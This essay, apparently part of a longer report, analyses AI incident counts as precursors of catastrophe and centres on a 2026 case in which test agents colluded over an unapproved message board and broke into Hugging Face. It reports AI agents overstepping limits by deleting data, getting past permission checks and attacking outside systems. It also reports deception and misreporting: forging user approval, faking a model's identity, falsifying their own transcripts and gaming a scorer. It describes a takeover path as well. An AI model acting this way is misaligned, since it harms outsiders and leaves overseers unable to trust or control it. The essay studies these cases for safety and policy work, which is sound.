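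IT之家's *报告称2026年已记录1664起AI失控事件，7月环比增93.76%* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the observatory's later counts as 158 incidents in June 2026 and 306 in July, a rise of 94%. June was unusually low, since the months from January to May averaged 240 incidents if the year's total of 1,664 runs to the end of July. The July figure works out at about 10 incidents a day, the same as in the 32 days to 12 March, so the rise returned the count to its level of four months earlier, assuming the observatory had kept its search terms and scoring unchanged.

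Nobody knows why June was low. Models may have improved, or users may have grown used to agents ignoring instructions and stopped posting about it. The rise in July also has several possible explanations. One is the breach that month involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. News of it may have made users more alert and led them to report behaviour they would have ignored in June, much as American mines reported 67% more near misses after a fatal year.

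Most of the year's cases came from software developers who use AI at work, according to Eastern Eye's *AI is lying, bypassing safeguards and ignoring instructions* (2026). Confidentiality may prevent people who use AI in hospitals or government offices from posting screenshots, and casual users may not recognise an incident. Companies' own monitoring also has gaps. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38% of the incidents.

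Companies are also changing how they report incidents. In September 2026, OpenAI introduced a framework for reporting misalignment and disclosed six more incidents, as Mike Wheatley (2026) reports in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'*. A company that discloses incidents will look worse in any database than one that discloses none. English hospitals had the same problem when staff began to use the national reporting system.

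### Are these incidents precursors?

Shaffer Shane and colleagues found no catastrophic scheming, but they call much of what they found precursor behaviour. Agents already disregard direct instructions, get around safeguards and give users false information to finish a task. The researchers think the harm has usually been small because agents work mostly with code and data, which people can often restore from backups. Once companies give agents control over money, infrastructure or physical equipment, the same tendencies will do more damage. More capable models might also pursue their goals more strategically. The researchers therefore suggest tracking these behaviours as an early warning, as aviation does with near misses.

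In several of their cases, how bad an agent's mistake could be depended largely on what the agent had access to. An agent at Amazon's cloud division caused a 13-hour outage when it decided to delete and rebuild part of a system. Another agent destroyed a live system that held two and a half years of students' work. A stranger asked an agent in charge of a cryptocurrency fund for a small sum, and the agent gave away about $270,000 in tokens. The token's price fell by 60%.

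The comparison with aviation does not fully support the researchers' suggestion that a rising *rate* of such behaviour may signal a rising risk of serious incidents. Aviation's reporting systems mainly find particular hazards, and among the large American airlines, those with more incidents did not have a higher risk of death.

Some AI incidents are precursors even in the narrower sense used for nuclear plants. Suppose three barriers protect a company from permanently losing its data. A permission check stops 90% of destructive commands, a confirmation request stops 80% of the rest, and backups restore 95% of whatever is deleted. These figures are invented, but the nuclear regulator uses the same method.

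| Event | Barriers left | Probability of permanent loss |
|---|---|---|
| Agent issues a destructive command | check, confirmation, backup | 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 1 in 1,000 |
| Agent gets around the permission check | confirmation, backup | 0.2 × 0.05 = 1 in 100 |
| Agent deletes the data without asking | backup | 0.05 = 1 in 20 |

The observatory has recorded events like all three. In one, an agent that couldn't delete certain files looked for another way to do it. In another, Google's coding tool Antigravity misunderstood a request to clear a cache and erased a user's entire drive, including years of photographs, without asking first. A simple count gives these events equal weight, but in the example the third is 50 times as dangerous as the first.

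As with the diesel generators, the barriers may not fail independently. If an agent treats a blocked action as a problem to solve, it may get around the second barrier for the same reason it got around the first. One agent in the observatory's records wrote itself a message approving the release of a website. The message appeared to come from the user, so a step that was supposed to require a human's consent offered no protection.

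Nobody has a tested event tree for the catastrophe that most worries the researchers, an AI that nobody can bring back under control. The steps between an agent that lies about saving a file and one that evades all human control are a matter of argument. The first may turn out to be a precursor of the second, but that claim lacks the support engineers could give for calling a stuck valve a precursor of an accident.

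The causes may also differ. Shaffer Shane and colleagues write that the more severe harms in their data are hard to attribute to strategic scheming. The deleted databases, the token crash and the outage may have come from misread instructions, poor judgement of consequences or a user's manipulation. The most strategic behaviour, the attack on the matplotlib maintainer, did comparatively little harm. The damaging cases and the deceptive cases therefore overlap little, which is evidence against the common cause claim, at least for immediate causes. Weak safeguards and hasty deployment could still contribute to both.

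If so, the total could fall while the more worrying incidents increase. Suppose agents make 300 clumsy mistakes and 10 deliberate deceptions a month. Better models cut the mistakes to 100, while deceptions triple to 30. The total drops from 310 to 130, and someone watching only the total would conclude that agents had become safer. Shaffer Shane and colleagues suggest tracking the share of incidents that look strategic, and the observatory now reports that a growing proportion are of higher severity. However, the observatory rates severity by the degree of deception or misalignment, so the trend doesn't directly measure harm or severity potential.

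### Why old counts say little about new models

AI models last for months, so an analyst who found that one model's minor failures predicted serious ones would have little time to use the finding before another model replaced it. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI all released new models between November 2025 and March 2026, and the incidents at the end of the observatory's first study involved many systems that hadn't existed at the start. A mine, by contrast, can have the same roof for decades, so an inspector can learn something about next year's risk from its past rock falls.

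There is also no record from which to estimate severity potential. None of the 698 incidents was a catastrophe, but by the usual 95% standard the severity potential could still be as high as 1 in 230. At ten incidents a day, that would mean a catastrophe about every three weeks. The true figure could also be a million times smaller. American mines provided 668 fatal years with which to test whether lesser events predict deaths, but the same test can't be done for AI catastrophes because none has been recorded.

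The chance that an incident ends in disaster is also unlikely to stay constant. If a new model ignores instructions half as often as the old one, but companies use it in systems where ignoring instructions is ten times as likely to end in disaster, expected disasters increase fivefold while incidents halve. The chance can also fall, for example when a company removes an agent's permission to delete live data, even if the agent ignores instructions as often as before.

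Copies of a model can fail together. Suppose 1,000 companies use the same model and each has a 1% chance of a serious failure in any month. If the failures are independent, about ten companies will have one every month, and everyone will see the problem. But suppose the failures all come from one hidden fault, which some event sets off in 1% of months, and all 1,000 companies then fail at once, as the diesel generators did at Fukushima. The average is still ten failures a month, but there is a better than even chance that five years will pass without any.

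Identical copies of a model also make incidents harder to count. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether one model's fault across many deployments should count as one incident or many. The observatory merges reports about the same product and the same kind of action within 60 days if the descriptions are similar enough, so it may sometimes count two users' separate losses as one event. But shared faults are easier to learn from, because one good report can lead a developer to a fault in every copy. A single update may then remove it from all of them, whereas a railway has to retrain its drivers one by one.

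Developers' efforts to fix visible faults may cause the most serious problem with incident counts. They train models not to do what users and testers complain about. If a model deletes files without permission 1,000 times a month and quietly falsifies results 10 times, training that prevents nine tenths of the deletions cuts total misconduct by 89% without preventing any of the falsifications. Training could also make matters worse, because penalising a model only for the lies developers catch could teach it to tell lies that are harder to catch.

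Somebody noticed every case the observatory recorded, and in several of them the AI itself revealed the deception. One agent, asked by its user to start Claude Opus, failed to do so, pretended to be Opus for seven hours, and then confessed. Grok, xAI's chatbot, spent months telling a user about review queues and ticket numbers that did not exist, and admitted this when the user confronted it. The count therefore depends partly on how readily a model admits to deception. A later model that deceived users just as often but never confessed would produce fewer recorded incidents.

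### Measuring misconduct in tests

In tests, researchers know the exposure because they know how many times they ran a model, and they can examine every run instead of depending on volunteers. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data transfers during a routine test of hacking skills and found that AI agents had acted against real people and organisations, according to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026). Lagonsin (2026) reports in *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* that AISI then reviewed 122 runs of seven models and found 19 actions outside the permitted scope, in 10 of the runs.

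This gives a rate that the observatory can't provide. About 8% of runs included at least one such action, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 4 to 14% if the runs were independent. But AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some safety filters, so the rate doesn't apply to ordinary use. It also combines runs from seven models that may have behaved very differently.

In the most serious case, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project. AISI examined the reasons in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, published on 23 October 2026.

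Repeating such a test on newer models would show whether they attack less often, but a lower rate could mean either that they behave better in general or that they do so only when they suspect a test. Shaffer Shane and colleagues raise the same problem about experiments on scheming. Suppose a new model attacks in 10% of test runs. If it suspects a test in 60% of runs and never attacks in those, it attacks in 25% of the rest. Its rate in real use could be closer to 25% than to 10%, because it might have less reason for suspicion there.

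Models can also mistake real use for a test. Google's Gemini did so in one of the observatory's cases and took this into account in its answers to the user. If a model treated its situation as a test equally often in tests and in real use, its attack rate in tests would be a better guide to its behaviour outside them.

To compare models fairly, researchers must give them all the same tasks. For example, they could run two models many times through the same test scenarios and find that model A cheats in 1% of runs and model B in 50%.

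Because both models face the same scenarios, differences in popularity or in users' willingness to complain can't distort the ranking. A company choosing an agent for similar tasks has good reason to prefer model A. Someone who saw only posts on X might conclude the opposite, because a popular model can draw more complaints than an obscure one even if it cheats much less often.

The ranking doesn't show which model is more likely to be involved in a disaster. Model B cheats 50 times as often as model A, but model A would be more dangerous per task if companies gave it work in which cheating was 100 times as likely to cause serious damage. Cheating on a test may also have little in common with the behaviour that would lead to a catastrophe.

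To find out whether cheating rates in tests predict serious incidents, researchers would have to compare them with the number of such incidents per session in real use, as Bayona and colleagues compared control scores with later injuries on building sites. The developers hold most of the session data. They would also have a reason to do well in any public ranking, and the easiest way might be to train their models on scenarios like those in the tests. Cheating rates could then fall sharply in the tests but much less in ordinary use.

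## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident: one event read as a precursor

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills broke into the systems of the model-sharing site Hugging Face without being told to. In a count of AI incidents, this attack is one entry, the same as a chatbot inventing ticket numbers. An analyst using the nuclear regulator's method would instead ask what else would have had to go wrong for it to end in catastrophe, and how likely that was.

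### What the agents did

The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must break into a program through one particular weakness and retrieve a hidden code. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks, and each agent was supposed to work alone and without internet access. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* gives the fullest account of what followed. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) carried out the investigation for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, together with the safety group Redwood Research.

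About 1,200 agents discovered they could leave messages for one another in an internal service for software packages. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July. Many had tasks that could not be solved as set, so they looked for ways to cheat. Within hours they could work out the hidden code for any task. But they had read a published description of ExploitGym and concluded that the automated scorer would reject a code obtained this way, so they spent days trying to find ways to deceive it.

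On 11 July this search led the agents to Hugging Face, where they tried to find out how the scorer worked. About 700 of them joined the attack. They ran commands on dozens of servers, gained administrator-level access to part of the network and copied some private data. None of this could have improved their scores, because OpenAI's version of the scorer didn't check how an agent had obtained the code.

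Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents already had the answers and focused more on the scorer, although some accounts say the agents were trying to steal the answers. Guarding the answers better would therefore probably not have stopped the attack.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July and disclosed the break-in three days later, without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI noticed only on 19 July, when other agents gained administrator access to one of its own research clusters. It connected the two events the next day.

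### Earlier signals

OpenAI had several chances to stop the agents sooner, according to the company's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and accompanying technical report.

| Date | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent using a message board and reaching the internet without permission | The leaders of the July response did not know about the board |
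| 27 June | Unusual network activity, which they traced to ExploitGym agents using a message board | On-call staff advised that the test need not stop |
| 5 July | Agents had overloaded the package service and taken administrator control of it | Staff took the service offline and fixed the known flaws, and testing resumed on 7 July |

The agents had a new message board by 8 July. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed some signs and failed to act on others. In its announcement, OpenAI concedes that some of the signals "should have" triggered an earlier response, while the technical report says "could have".

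These events were precursors in the same sense as the vapour clouds at Texas City. They involved the same service and behaviour as the later attack, and the June event also involved the same test. In July, the security team treated the problem as a compromised server, which it knew how to repair, and did not realise that the agents would look for another way in. Similarly, Madsen found that people at airlines learned from near misses that fitted a category they already recognised.

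### What the investigators could examine

Wijk and colleagues worked at OpenAI for six days. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI gave them the contents of the main message board and about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their text, but they write that they noted every important removal.

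The agreed period ran from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the break-in at OpenAI. The investigators also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its handling of the incident. They did not examine whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is the most important question for a precursor analysis. They also could not run new tests on the unreleased research model behind about 95% of the attacking agents, because OpenAI had restricted access to it.

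The transcripts were too long for the three investigators to read, so they gave much of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind the other 5%. It made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was analysing. Wijk and colleagues can't rule out that it deliberately misled them. In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified part of the record of their own actions. The falsifications the investigators found were small, obvious experiments, but more skilful ones would have been harder to find. The numbers of agents and messages are therefore more reliable than the account of why the agents acted as they did.

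### Four patterns and an "outlier"

OpenAI names four patterns of misbehaviour that contributed to the incident:

- Reward hacking means getting a high score by cheating. In training, OpenAI's systems had rewarded some successful cheats, and the research model's attempts to probe its surroundings became more frequent.
- The agents persisted with tasks that seemed impossible. Before the incident, no OpenAI model had solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore nearly 50 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.
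- Agents communicated without permission. OpenAI trains its models to work in teams using an official tool, and believes that they extended this habit to situations where they were supposed to work alone.
- Agents adopted goals from one another. One agent wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure and paused. Another then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first agent treated this as authorisation and continued.

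The technical report describes the incident as an outlier that required a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, persistent models and messages from other agents. If each of these were present in one test in ten, independently of the others, all three would coincide in one test in 1,000. But they were not independent, because persistent agents with impossible tasks looked for help, which is how the message board began. If impossible tasks occurred in one test in ten, and each of the other two conditions then followed nine times out of ten, all three would coincide in about one test in 12.

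The record also suggests that the combination was not very rare. Agents had built a message board during training in May. *'Warning shots' for AI*, a page by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, reports that in May and June OpenAI agents made roughly 17,000 edits to a German programming wiki, which they used to share answers and ways around restrictions.

On the day it published the technical report, OpenAI also called the incident a "warning shot" for itself and the world. The two descriptions are hard to reconcile, since a freak coincidence would give other companies little reason to worry. The earlier message boards fit the "warning shot" description better.

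### How far along which path?

A precursor analysis requires a specified path to a catastrophe, so the result depends on which catastrophe the analyst chooses. For a crippling attack on a hospital or a bank, the agents had completed most of the steps, and the main one left was choosing a different target. 80,000 Hours points out that nobody knows what a similar group of agents would have done to such a target.

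The path to an AI takeover is much longer. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, has described a possible path in a personal capacity. In it, agents set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company, weaken the systems meant to detect it and draw in newer models. Meanwhile, the company hands the agents more of its work, until they control the company and can seize power from governments and armies that depend on its AI.

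| Step | What had happened by the end of July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents work together against their instructions | About 1,200 did |
| They take over the company's computers | They gained administrator access to one research cluster |
| They hide from the people who oversee them | They mostly tried to fool the automated scorer, but OpenAI still took 11 days to notice the new board's effects |
| They survive attempts to remove them | The message board returned after the repairs of 5 July, but OpenAI then shut the models down |
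| They draw in newer models | A different unreleased model found keys that earlier agents had left behind, and used them on 19 July |
| The company and governments come to depend on them | This did not happen |

Cotra judged that, compared with the simple cheating of six months earlier, the incident felt more than halfway to a takeover. This judgement of distance can't be converted into a probability. In the earlier reactor example, a plant that has lost the grid and one diesel generator is halfway to core damage, but the chance that the other two machines also fail is only 1 in 2,500. If those machines were in poor repair, the plant would still be halfway to core damage, but the chance could be close to 1.

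She also expected that within about six months, by the end of February 2027, agents would be capable of setting up a hidden operation. That forecast is easier to check, although agents could have the capability without using it.

### Why nobody can calculate a probability

Nobody fully knows what stopped the agents, so an analyst can't estimate how often that barrier will fail. Hugging Face's security team cut off the last of them, but most, including all the coordinators that the investigators identified, had already stopped simultaneously early on 12 July. Wijk and colleagues don't know why.

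Some agents refused to take part. One wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical" and left. But when the attack began, 533 agents had been on the message board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them soon joined in, so individual refusals were a weak barrier.

OpenAI has published some figures resembling failure probabilities. In a new test based on ExploitGym, the setup it uses for customers reduced the models' tendency to break into infrastructure more than 100-fold. OpenAI also found that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But OpenAI tested the system on an attack it already understood, and an alert helps only if someone acts on it. In June, staff knew about the message board and let the test continue. OpenAI has since told staff who receive the most severe alerts to pause the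 activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The nuclear method also relies on failure rates that engineers can measure. A valve fails through wear or a fault, and it doesn't search for a way round the next valve or tell other valves what it found. Suppose each of 1,200 agents has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a way out of its test environment. The chance that at least one succeeds is:

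1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.70

If the agents are isolated, on average about one gets out. If they share a message board, one success can release all 1,200.

The few measured rates for lesser events vary enormously. 80,000 Hours reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three cases in which its models had intruded on real companies, or about one in 47,000 runs. In the British tests described earlier, agents acted outside the permitted scope in 10 of 122 runs, nearly 4,000 times as often. The two rates measure different things under different safeguards, so neither would apply to a third company's tests.

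The probabilities of the later steps to an AI takeover are only guesses. If four steps remain, and informed people put the chance of each, given the previous ones, anywhere between 1 in 100 and 1 in 2, then the chance of all four lies between 1 in 100 million and 1 in 16. The American nuclear industry and its regulator once disagreed by a factor of 30 about the frequency of core damage, even though they agreed on the steps that lead to it. There is no such agreement on the steps to a takeover.

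### Will there be a warning, and will anyone act on it?

In debates on AI, a warning shot is a limited harmful event that people take as evidence of a much larger danger. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has used aviation to argue that developers will learn what they need to know from small failures in time. The response to the July incident gives this view some support. OpenAI locked away the research model, paused its largest planned training run and now requires monitoring of the reasoning in many more of its tests. Anthropic searched its own tests for similar cases and disclosed three. According to 80,000 Hours, more than 100 companies signed a call for collective defence against AI-driven cyberattacks, but the call contained no binding commitments.

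Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who regard superhuman AI as a threat to human survival, argue that the worst failure may come without warning, or after a warning that nobody acted on. Events in the weeks before the attack strongly support the second possibility. The July incident can't settle the first, because these agents did little to hide from people. Agents that tried to avoid human attention would cause fewer visible incidents, so the most dangerous systems might give the least warning. Aviation doesn't have this problem, because cracks in a wing aren't deliberately hidden from inspectors. The aviation industry also survives its accidents and can learn from them, which nobody could do after an AI takeover.

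Others object to the term "warning shot" itself. Someone who fires a warning shot is threatening a second, more dangerous one, so calling a computer break-in a warning shot assumes that something worse is coming, which is the point in dispute. A sceptic can describe the same event as a badly secured test.

One way to avoid assuming the conclusion is to ask how much more likely the event would be if the larger danger were real:

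new odds = old odds × (probability of the event if the danger is real ÷ probability if it is not)

Suppose, for illustration, that the July incident was five times as likely if AI systems tend to escape human control as they improve. Someone who previously gave this tendency a 1% chance of being real should now give it about 5%, and someone who gave it 50% should now give it about 83%. Both have learned from the event, but they still disagree about whether it was a warning. A sceptic would choose a factor smaller than five because OpenAI had switched off safeguards and set impossible tasks.

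OpenAI explains the label by calling the incident evidence that agents without proper safeguards can get around technical controls, collaborate through unapproved channels and take dangerous actions that nobody directed. This is a more modest claim than a prediction of takeover, and a sceptic about takeover can accept it because the agents did all of these things.

### What the reporting rules captured

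California's law SB 53 requires the largest AI developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days of discovering them. At a hearing on 10 August, a deputy director of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said the attack "did not meet the threshold", according to the news site Mission Local.

KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the law covers incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes safety tests of this kind. The article leaves out the law's clause on deceptive models, and it is unclear whether the falsified transcripts fall under it. ExploitGym was designed to measure hacking, not to provoke deception, which suggests that they do. But the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer, and there is no standard way to measure whether that materially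 increased the risk of a catastrophe.

The gap was partly deliberate. Lawmakers narrowed the reporting requirement for hacking incidents to cases with physical harm, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI safety law beats New York's to finish line*. The New York bill under discussion at the time also covered incidents that could have caused serious harm but didn't. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack.

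A threshold based on actual harm excludes most precursors. If American nuclear plants had to report only injuries and damaged cores, the regulator would never have heard about most of the events it analyses. A broader rule might have helped here. If unauthorised internet access by an agent had been reportable within 15 days, the deadline for reporting the late May event would have passed about a month before the attack on Hugging Face. The state might still have learned nothing, because the staff who saw the event would first have had to recognise its importance.

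OpenAI did notify authorities in the European Union, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief by Zaheed Kara published in September 2026. But the EU's rules don't require an independent investigation or oblige developers to share the lessons with one another. GovAI, a research organisation, makes seven proposals for American states and the EU:

- require developers to report near misses as well as incidents;
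- include events during training, testing and internal use;
- require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases;
- make it easier to trace an agent's actions to its developer;
- specify which data developers must preserve;
- try out legal protection for companies that report early and candidly;
- require plans to fix the faults, check that developers carry them out, and share the lessons across the industry.

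The first two would have made the rules apply to the events of May and June. The third addresses the weakness of the investigation by Wijk and colleagues, who depended on OpenAI's invitation and accepted its limits on what they could examine.

In October 2026, the White House's Super Intelligence Force, named after the administration's term for AI, declared that companies must disclose incidents involving their models and remedy any harm, as first reported in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). The declaration followed Anthropic's disclosure that a model had sent 20 incomplete visa applications through a real State Department website. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but the form had failed to load, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). The department processed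 none of the applications. *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026) reports that the Force called these requirements a national security obligation but specified no penalties.

Later that month, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance with definitions that suit precursors better than California's. As Hoefer describes the guidance, a "control incident" occurs when an agent takes significant, uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if no outsider is affected. A control near miss is an event that falls short of a control incident but creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. By these definitions, OpenAI's agents had probably caused a control incident by late May.

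The guidance excludes cases in which an adversary's instructions are the primary cause, such as a command hidden in a web page. That could make some cases hard to classify. In July, for example, many of the agents broke the rules after reading messages from other agents, which work much like hidden commands. The July incident as a whole would still count, because the first agents acted without any such prompting.

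Even under a strict duty to report immediately, a company can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. Another of Anthropic's models sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July 2026, and the company detected it only in late September. For this reason, the guidance also recommends that developers keep logs that agents can't alter, and that they restart an agent only after reconstructing what it did.

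Hoefer warns that candid reports create a legal risk for the companies that write them. A report that helps others prevent the next incident may also show a court what engineers knew and when. For this reason, GovAI proposes protecting early and candid reporting. Aviation's confidential reporting system has long offered pilots similar protection.
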